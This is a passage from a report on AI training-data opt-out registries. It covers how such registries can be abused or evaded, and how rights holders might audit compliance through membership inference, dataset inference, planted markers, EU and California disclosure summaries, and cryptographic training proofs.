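Content ID is much more exclusive. Only 7,626 rights holders had access in 2025, and 4,454 used it. YouTube restricts access because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. Bechtold and colleagues found that the system protected major labels' music better than independent labels' music, and attributed the imbalance mainly to the access rules. The trolls got in despite those rules, so excluding small owners does not guarantee honest claims.

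The illustrator would find it hard to strictly prove that she owns a drawing, because no office issues a certificate of copyright when she finishes it. She could show sketches or a contract, but somebody would have to examine them. *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough* estimates that opting out 100 million images, at a minute each and $15 an hour, would cost artists $25 million in time. If a reviewer on the same wage spent ten minutes checking the evidence for each image, that would add $250 million. A large registry can therefore afford to check who its users are, but can examine ownership in only a small share of cases.

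### Developers who follow the letter of a list

Some operators hide behind false crawler names, but a developer can get around many opt-outs without disguising anything, for example by using old data. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* explains that a change to robots.txt does not affect datasets that developers have already collected, and that they may train on them years later. Spawning cites research which found that, in one year from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt came to restrict roughly a quarter or more of the text from the most important sites. A developer with a 2022 copy still has that text and can truthfully say that its crawler obeyed the rules at the time.

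In May 2023, Stability AI (2023) told a US House subcommittee that the datasets behind Stable Diffusion respected robots.txt. But LAION had compiled them before the model existed, so few artists had known of any reason to block a crawler. A claim of compliance may therefore mean little if the signals it refers to are old. The company also promised to honour opt-outs in later releases, so its claim isn't evidence of bad faith.

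Public datasets can also contain material whose owners had already objected. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* reports that researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and captions. A developer can download such a dataset without visiting the original sites, and the UK's rules for Google expressly allow this.

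Buying data would work in much the same way. A seller could strip out the web addresses, which would make a list of addresses useless, though a fingerprint check could still find copies. There seems to be no documented case of a developer buying data to avoid an opt-out list. *Training AI on User-Generated Content* recounts that authors who sued Meta alleged its engineers had filtered copyright lines out of training data. The allegation concerns books, not a registry, but such a filter could also delete a written rights reservation.

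Training on another model's output is harder to detect, because the developer can check every generated image against a registry and find no match. *Yes, But Not Always* raises the possibility of escaping an opt-out this way but doesn't document a developer doing it.

A developer could also check a fingerprint registry but count only identical codes as matches. It would then keep most resized copies of the heron picture. This too is only a possibility. A registry could prevent it by setting the matching threshold itself.

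### Altered and crafted files

Ordinary crops and borders defeat some fingerprints by accident, and deliberate changes can be much more effective. Shubham Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London reported in 2022 that they could alter more than 99.9% of test images so that common perceptual hashes no longer matched them, while preserving what the images showed.

A user might alter a protected picture to get it past a generator's upload check, and a data seller might alter listed works to hide them from a customer. Evidence from real services is less clear. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that unauthorised clips had more than 250 million views despite Content ID. But uploaders may not have altered the clips, since some owners may never have supplied a reference file for Content ID to match against.

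The opposite attack makes an unrelated file match. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would use a fingerprinting method called NeuralHash to check photographs for known child abuse images. Within days, outside programmers published pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple answered that a second, secret fingerprint on its servers would catch these false matches, and later abandoned the plan.

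A crafted file could get around an opt-out registry's ownership check. A competitor could submit a picture they own, altered so that its code matches the illustrator's heron, and a developer would then leave out the heron. The registry proposed in the EU study would be even easier to abuse, because it would store only codes and never receive the picture. The competitor could compute the heron picture's code and register it.

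A second fingerprint, made by a secret method, would help against both kinds of attack, as long as attackers could not test their files against it. But owners would have to hand over their pictures or run software that could reveal the method. The public also could not check matches, as anyone can with an open standard such as the ISCC.

### What a public list gives away

A list of web addresses can lead people straight to the works it is meant to protect, though there is no record of anyone using a registry this way. If Spawning had published the addresses in its registry, a developer who didn't care about consent could have used them to find high-quality art.

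Lists of hashes reveal less, but anyone who already has a picture can compute its hash and look it up. A woman's former partner could use this to find out whether she had registered an intimate photograph. If the illustrator also drew political cartoons under another name, two entries from one account could identify her.

Search tools create a related risk of exposing personal data. Have I Been Trained let people find sensitive data about themselves in the training set, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. This is useful to the person concerned, but a stranger could run the same search.

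### Remedies and what they cost

Identity checks would stop impersonators and make it harder for banned users to return. Keller and colleagues explain that CommonsDB, the pilot registry of free works, gives each supplier a digital credential backed by a certificate under EU rules on electronic identification. A museum can meet this requirement more easily than an individual artist can. A registry could limit the burden by using light checks for someone who lists 50 pictures and much stricter ones for someone who lists a million, since a bulk entry can do more damage. Even with these checks, a company can prove who it is and still claim a song it doesn't own.

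A registry can penalize false claims only if it knows who made them. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools. US law also lets people sue over knowingly false takedown notices, but an entry in an opt-out registry isn't a takedown notice, so it would probably need its own rule. Heavy fines could deter honest owners from registering, such as an illustrator who isn't sure whether her contract gave a magazine the rights to her work. Punishing only deliberate falsehoods would protect her, but careless claimants would go unpunished.

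Dispute procedures can correct both fraudulent and mistaken entries, but only after someone notices them. YouTube's Content ID sends a dispute back to the claimant, which is much cheaper than using a neutral reviewer but less fair, because the claimant is the first judge of their own claim. YouTube accepted fewer than a quarter of counter-notices against removals in the second half of 2023.

The registry must also decide whether an entry stays in force while it is disputed. A developer that leaves a work out of one model because of a false entry can include the work in the next, but it can't easily undo training on a work whose owner did object. This is a good reason to keep disputed entries in force, even though false claimants would benefit from every delay.

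To catch claims on public-domain material, an opt-out registry could compare each new entry with CommonsDB, a register of free works, and ask the claimant to explain any match. It shouldn't reject matches automatically, because a new recording of an old song can have its own protection, as Shokin's did. CommonsDB's coverage is also limited. By June 2025, Wikimedia Commons alone had more than 117 million files, about 18 times the number of declarations in CommonsDB.

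False entries can also mark a protected work as free to use. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, notes that people have put Creative Commons licences on works they do not own. If someone did this to the heron picture, a developer might believe the licence. CommonsDB uses signatures to show who made a declaration, and plans to record why a work is in the public domain, where that information is available, so that others can check the reasoning.

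CommonsDB can publish all its data because it lists only works that anyone may reuse. An opt-out registry may need private lookup instead. In one method, the developer and the registry each scramble their own codes with a secret key, swap the results, and scramble what they receive with the same key. Identical codes still match after both steps, but neither side can read the rest of the other's list.

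Scrambling the codes works well for exact matches. Near-copies are harder to match because scrambling destroys the similarity between their codes, and methods that preserve it need more computing. A private list also makes false entries harder to find. The registry could let people look up single files and limit the number of queries, but the former partner could still check one photograph.

Checking the registry at training time is the best way to catch objections registered after a dataset was compiled. If LAION saved a link to an illustrator's picture of a heron in 2021 and she registered the picture in 2025, a developer training a model in 2026 would find her objection only by checking the registry at that point. Spawning, which supplied software for these checks, argues that they add little work to a modern training pipeline.

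Different kinds of data need different checks. Looking up addresses doesn't work for purchased files that have none, and fingerprint matching can't detect a new heron image generated by another model. A rule could close this second gap by requiring developers to record which models produced their training data and to honour the opt-outs that applied to those models. These records would be expensive to keep, and developers could omit sources they didn't want to disclose.

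## Checking compliance from outside

Anyone can test a do-not-generate promise by asking the service for the blocked work, as Hoag and colleagues did with 1,809 prompts. But passing such a test doesn't prove that a block is complete. A filter that fails on 1% of requests still has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 varied prompts. If users asked for a blocked character 100,000 times a day, that filter would let through about 1,000 pictures. The test also covers only the prompts the tester thought of, and the company can change its filter afterward.

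A do-not-train promise is harder to test because it concerns data that outsiders rarely see. The illustrator's server log may show that GPTBot fetched her page, but not whether OpenAI trained on it. A developer may also have got the heron picture from another site. She can look for traces of training in the model's behaviour, or rely on the developer to disclose something about its data.

### Testing one work at a time

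Membership inference is a test of whether one given item was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined the basic version, in which the tester sees only the model's outputs. It works because models usually predict items they trained on a little better than new ones. With an image generator, a tester would typically:

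1. Add a known amount of noise to the heron picture.
2. Have the model predict that noise.
3. Measure the error in the prediction, called the loss.
4. Conclude that the model trained on the picture if the loss is below a chosen threshold.

Loss alone is a weak test because a simple drawing on a white background may have a low loss in a model that never trained on it, while a detailed one may have a high loss even after training. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (Joseph and Hoshen, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each picture's loss before and after fine-tuning. If the heron's loss dropped sharply while the loss on other pictures hardly changed, the heron was probably in the fine-tuning data. On three fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion, this method found between 96.6% and 99.8% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen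 ones.

The illustrator could use this method against someone who had fine-tuned a public model on her portfolio. It can't check a model's original training, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. For that case, Joseph and Hoshen compare a picture's loss at one noise level with its loss at nearby levels in the same model. At the same 1% rate of false alarms, their method found 62.3% of the training images in a model trained on one collection of tiny pictures, but only 12.3% and 9.6% in models trained on two others. Both methods require the tester to feed noisy pictures into the model and read its predictions, which users of a hosted service generally can't do.

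Per-item tests also get weaker as training sets grow. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites a theoretical result that the tests' accuracy eventually falls to the level of guessing. Researchers often measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a trained-on item above an unseen one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun et al., 2025) applied a range of these tests to four open audio models. On three of them, every test had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.56. On the fourth, TANGO, the best test reached 0.71, probably because the model was trained on only 46,000 clips and so memorized each one more strongly.

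### Pooling many works

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many works to decide whether a model trained on the collection. It has four steps:

1. Collect the suspected works and an equal number of comparable works that the developer certainly didn't use.
2. Run several membership tests on every work.
3. Combine each work's results into one score.
4. Check whether the suspected works score higher on average than chance would explain.

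The number of works this takes depends on the strength of the per-item test. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For an AUC of 0.52, *d* is about 0.071. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting real use (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of accusing an innocent developer. The number of works needed in each group is then

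*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*² ≈ 2,500,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve positions for the 5% and the 80%.

The illustrator has 40 pictures. Even if a developer trained on all of them, she would have about a 9% chance of detecting it, and she would have a 5% chance of a positive result if the developer had used none. A better per-item test would help her a great deal:

| AUC of the per-item test | Works needed in each group | Chance of detection with 40 works |
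|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | about 2,500 | 9% |
| 0.55 | about 390 | 20% |
| 0.60 | about 96 | 48% |
| 0.70 | about 22 | 95% |

These figures assume the developer used every suspected work. If it used a random half of them, the gap between the averages would halve, and the illustrator would need four times as many works, or about 10,000 at an AUC of 0.52.

The audio results follow the same pattern. With a stricter 1% limit on false accusations, Proboszcz and colleagues needed 20 samples for TANGO, 300 each for FIGARO and AudioLDM2, and 900 for AudioGen. They concluded that most of the models required more samples than a single artist is likely to have, though a large media owner could supply them.

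A negative result proves very little in either kind of test. With 40 works and an AUC of 0.52, the illustrator would get a negative result 91% of the time even if the developer had used everything she drew.

Many tests of whether a language model was trained on particular works rely on the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which hosted services often hide. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) uses only the text the model writes, but the service must let customers fine-tune the model. The tester fine-tunes it on the suspected data, measures how much its answers change, and compares this with the change for data it was certainly not trained on. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* instead compares the suspect model with others that were certainly not trained on the works, but this can fail if the developer used fewer than half of the works.

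### Finding comparable unseen works

A rights holder also has to find the comparison group of works. The illustrator could use unpublished drawings, but they might be rougher or more recent than her published ones. The published drawings could then be easier for a model to predict even if it hadn't trained on them. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that even slight differences between the groups can cause false positives, and that a dishonest owner could choose an unsuitable comparison group to frame a developer.

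One solution is to generate the comparison group. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to redraw each suspected picture. This generator was of a different type from the one under test, because pictures from a model's own type tend to be unusually easy for it to process. The originals also went through the redrawing generator's compression step, so that both groups had the same digital traces.

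Łapacz and colleagues' method estimates what share of a collection the developer used. On one model, its estimates were off by 5.8 percentage points on average. But they didn't test it on collections that the developer had not used at all, which they considered a separate question that existing dataset inference already handles. The method therefore can't yet show that a developer honoured every opt-out, and an estimate of 3% could easily be an error.

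Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. Before a court relies on a test, it should know how often the test would wrongly flag a developer who didn't train on the disputed work. Measuring that rate properly would require training the same model many times without the work. An outsider doesn't have the money or the rest of the training data to do this, and testing the model on other works it wasn't trained on doesn't measure the same rate.

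They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A tester might compare how well a model predicts the real book and a copy with the name changed. The model would probably do better on the real one even if its developer had removed every excerpt of the book from the training data, because reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites often mention Harry Potter. Publishing a work changes what other people write, so the work can influence a model that was never trained on it.

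Near-copies cause a similar problem. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 200 news articles that had near-copies elsewhere, such as syndicated versions. They fine-tuned many copies of a language model, with and without each article, so they knew which models had seen it. They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of articles when the model had seen neither the article nor a near-copy. When the model had seen only a near-copy, the test wrongly flagged 99.7%. On Wikipedia passages, near-copies raised the error rate from 1.4% to 81%.

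Removing duplicates from the training data did not solve this. Liu and colleagues ran a standard filter and retrained the model, but near-copies that got through the filter still caused errors in more than 90% of cases. The test was more reliable when the other version was a paraphrase that shared almost no phrases with the original. It then flagged 10% of the unseen articles, against a target of 5%.

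How much this matters depends on what the developer promised. Suppose a newspaper runs a news agency's report and blocks GPTBot, but OpenAI gets the same report from another paper that allows the crawler. A positive test would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had ignored the block. But if the developer had promised to leave out every copy of the heron picture, training on a slightly cropped copy from the wallpaper site would break that promise, and a positive test would correctly indicate a violation.

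Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already described how a developer could use an auditor's false positives in court. The developer could cast doubt on every positive result by showing the judge how often the auditor's test flags unseen items that resemble the training data.

### When the developer is uncooperative

Most of these experiments assume that the developer isn't trying to hide anything. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, examined a developer that rewords texts before fine-tuning on them. On Wikipedia text, rewording cut the average AUC of eight tests from 0.68 to 0.60. When the researchers also removed names, numbers, dates and document structure, the average AUC fell to 0.53. The models stayed about as useful in both cases. By the formula above, a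 pooled test would need about 96 works after rewording, up from about 28, and about 1,100 after the removals as well.

The tests held up better when Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on, keeping an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 after the rewording. But the scores still shifted, which makes it hard to set in advance a threshold that a court could apply to every developer. Their experiments covered only text.

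### Planted markers

A rights holder can create the missing comparison group by planting a randomly chosen marker before publication. Suppose the illustrator generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the text of her page. Later she measures how well a language model predicts each string. If the developer didn't train on her page, the planted string is no more likely to rank highly than any other, so it has a 1% chance of being among the 10 best predicted.

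The risk of a false accusation is at most *k*/*N*, where *N* is the number of possible strings and the owner counts a rank of *k* or better as a positive. Zhang and colleagues consider this test sound because the owner chooses the string at random and nobody else has a reason to repeat it. She would have to record the list of possible strings and her choice before the developer collected the page, or the developer could say that she had picked the string afterwards.

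The test may still miss training that took place, because it works only if the model remembers the marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented passages in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. Existing tests could not detect that the model had been trained on the books. Detection of the planted passages reached an AUC of 0.75, but only when the passages were long and appeared many times.

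A developer that removes duplicates may delete repeated passages without knowing they are traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests planting slightly different versions to prevent this. It says publishers can hide the passages from readers while leaving them visible to a crawler, but acknowledges that a developer who looks for them could remove them.

A watermark spreads the marker through a whole text. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then slightly favours words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that testers can detect this when only 5% of the training text has the watermark. But Apertus, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 5% of that is 750 billion, more than any newspaper has published.

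Markers help only with works published after the owner adds them. If the illustrator adds one to her site today, it won't be in the copies that crawlers collected last year or in the nine copies on other people's sites. A marker in the page's text also wouldn't show whether an image generator trained on the drawing. If a test finds no trace of the marker in a model, the developer may have honoured her opt-out, removed the marker, or trained on the page without the model memorising it.

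Owners of older works can still try to get the model to reproduce them. If a model outputs several unusual sentences from a novel in response to a short prompt that contains none of the text, it is very unlikely to have done so by chance. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence that the model was trained on that text, though the developer may have got it from a pirated copy or a long quotation. A plot summary is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the plot from Wikipedia.

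### Checks that need the developer's help

None of these outside tests can prove that a work was absent. Some checks that use the developer's own records can, if the records are complete:

| Check | Whom outsiders must trust | Can it prove absence? |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable open dataset | The developer, to publish everything it used | Yes, for copies the search can recognise |
| EU training-data summary | The developer, to describe its sources accurately | No |
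| California disclosure | The developer, to describe its datasets accurately | No |
| Court-ordered inspection | The developer, to hand over everything, and the experts who search it | Yes, for the data handed over |
| Independent audit | The auditor, and the developer to show everything | Yes, for the data shown |
| Cryptographic proof | The proof method and the software that makes the records | Yes, for exact data in the recorded training run |

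A searchable dataset is the simplest check for an artist to use. A match on Have I Been Trained showed that a picture was in LAION-5B, but not that a particular developer had downloaded it. To settle that, the developer would have to publish a list of the files it trained on after all filtering. Publishing the files would give everyone copies of works whose owners may object. A list of links and fingerprints would avoid this, although the links would gradually stop working and the fingerprints would miss some altered copies.

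### What the EU summaries contain

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, which the European Commission's AI Office published in July 2025. The template covers public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, as well as how the provider dealt with rights reservations.

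Under the Commission's template, most providers must list only the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken, and small companies may list fewer. A national newspaper could therefore learn that a developer crawled its site after it had opted out. The illustrator's small site would probably fall below the cut-off, so its absence from the list wouldn't show that the developer left it out. If the portfolio platform that shows her work is on the list, she still won't know whether the developer took her page.

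When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found only four published summaries, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that may not have been meant as one. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

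The researchers graded the five documents against 242 criteria. Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The Phi-4 document got a D and an F. It answered the question of whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The grades measure how clear, complete and usable a document is, not whether the developer removed the works it says it removed.

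California's AB 2013 also requires developers to publish summaries of their training datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says that an illustrator might learn the source of a dataset and when the developer collected it, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI is challenging the law. A federal judge refused to suspend it for the company while the case continues. An appeal court heard xAI's objection on 18 November 2026 but had not published a decision by 28 November.

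In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) criticises both laws for leaving the practices and standards behind a dataset hidden. For opt-outs, these can matter more than the names of the sources. For example, a developer might truthfully report that it checked a fingerprint registry without disclosing how similar two fingerprints had to be to count as a match.

### Inspection and audits

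Courts can order a developer to disclose far more than the public summaries contain. Midjourney's training images, for example, are due to go into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. Ertan and colleagues assume in their model of a dispute that the judge never sees the training data, which is too pessimistic as a general rule. They also point out that the ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic relied on documents and the company's admissions, not on tests of the model. Unlike membership inference, internal records can show where a developer got its data and what its staff knew.

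If the disclosed data is complete, experts can search it for the disputed works, and finding no match is good evidence that the works weren't in it. But someone has to sue first, and the case has to get far enough for the court to order disclosure. Large studios can afford this, but an illustrator with 40 pictures usually can't. Courts also tend to keep the data confidential, so the illustrator couldn't search the Midjourney files for her own work.

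An independent auditor could check on behalf of many owners at once. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explains that auditing depends on the developer trusting the auditor with the training data. Owners also have to trust the auditor, because they can't repeat the search. And they have to trust that the developer has shown the auditor the data it used, not a cleaned copy. The auditor could reduce that risk by comparing the data with download logs and purchase records.

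The auditor would have to search the whole dataset to answer a question about one artist. Suppose a dataset has 5 billion images, including 10,000 that should have been left out, and the auditor examines a random million. The auditor would find two of these on average, and none about 14% of the time. If the dataset contained only one forbidden image, the sample would have a one in 5,000 chance of including it. A full search would avoid this problem, and perceptual hashes make it practical.

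### Cryptographic proofs of training data

Cryptographic methods are meant to reduce the need to trust the developer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the dataset that will no longer match if the dataset is changed. The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the data is true without revealing the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a developer could use such proofs to answer an auditor's questions about a private dataset.

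*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and finished model, then proves that training on that data produced the model. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that the answer is correct. In principle, they could ask the developer to compare every training image with a registry's perceptual hashes and prove that it found no match. The check would be only as good at catching altered copies as the hash is, and it would not reveal the dataset or the developer's trade secrets to the public.

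The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Training involves very many steps, each of which depends on the one before, so proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, report that one earlier system took just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, and they consider such methods generally too slow to be practical. Statistical checks need less computation and look for signs that a model learned its declared data in the declared order. They can't reliably detect undeclared extra data, which is what someone who has opted out wants to rule out.

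Liu and Sharma propose a faster method. At each training step, software records codes for the data used and for the model's parameters before and after. It links the records so that nobody can alter one without breaking the chain. The system then repeats a random selection of steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded result. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. Anyone can use the finished record to check whether a given item was in the training data.

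The record protects a single artist less than this suggests. In the tests, the system repeated 1% of the training steps. A developer that secretly used extra data in 500 steps would escape detection less than 1% of the time, but one that added the illustrator's 40 pictures, one per step, would escape about 67% of the time. Repeating more steps would catch more cheating but take more computation. The codes for the data also match only exact content, so proof that one file of the heron was absent doesn't rule out a resized copy.

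The method still requires some trust. In its fast version, the records come from a disguised program running on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't forge or modify it. The person checking the record must also know the model's true starting point. If the developer began with an older model that had already trained on the heron, even a perfect record of the later training wouldn't show it.

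The method also requires openness that most large developers don't offer. It works fully when the developer publishes the training data along with the model. If only the weights are public, outsiders can still check that particular test items were not in the training data. If people can use a model only through a company's servers, the method can't certify anything about the training data.
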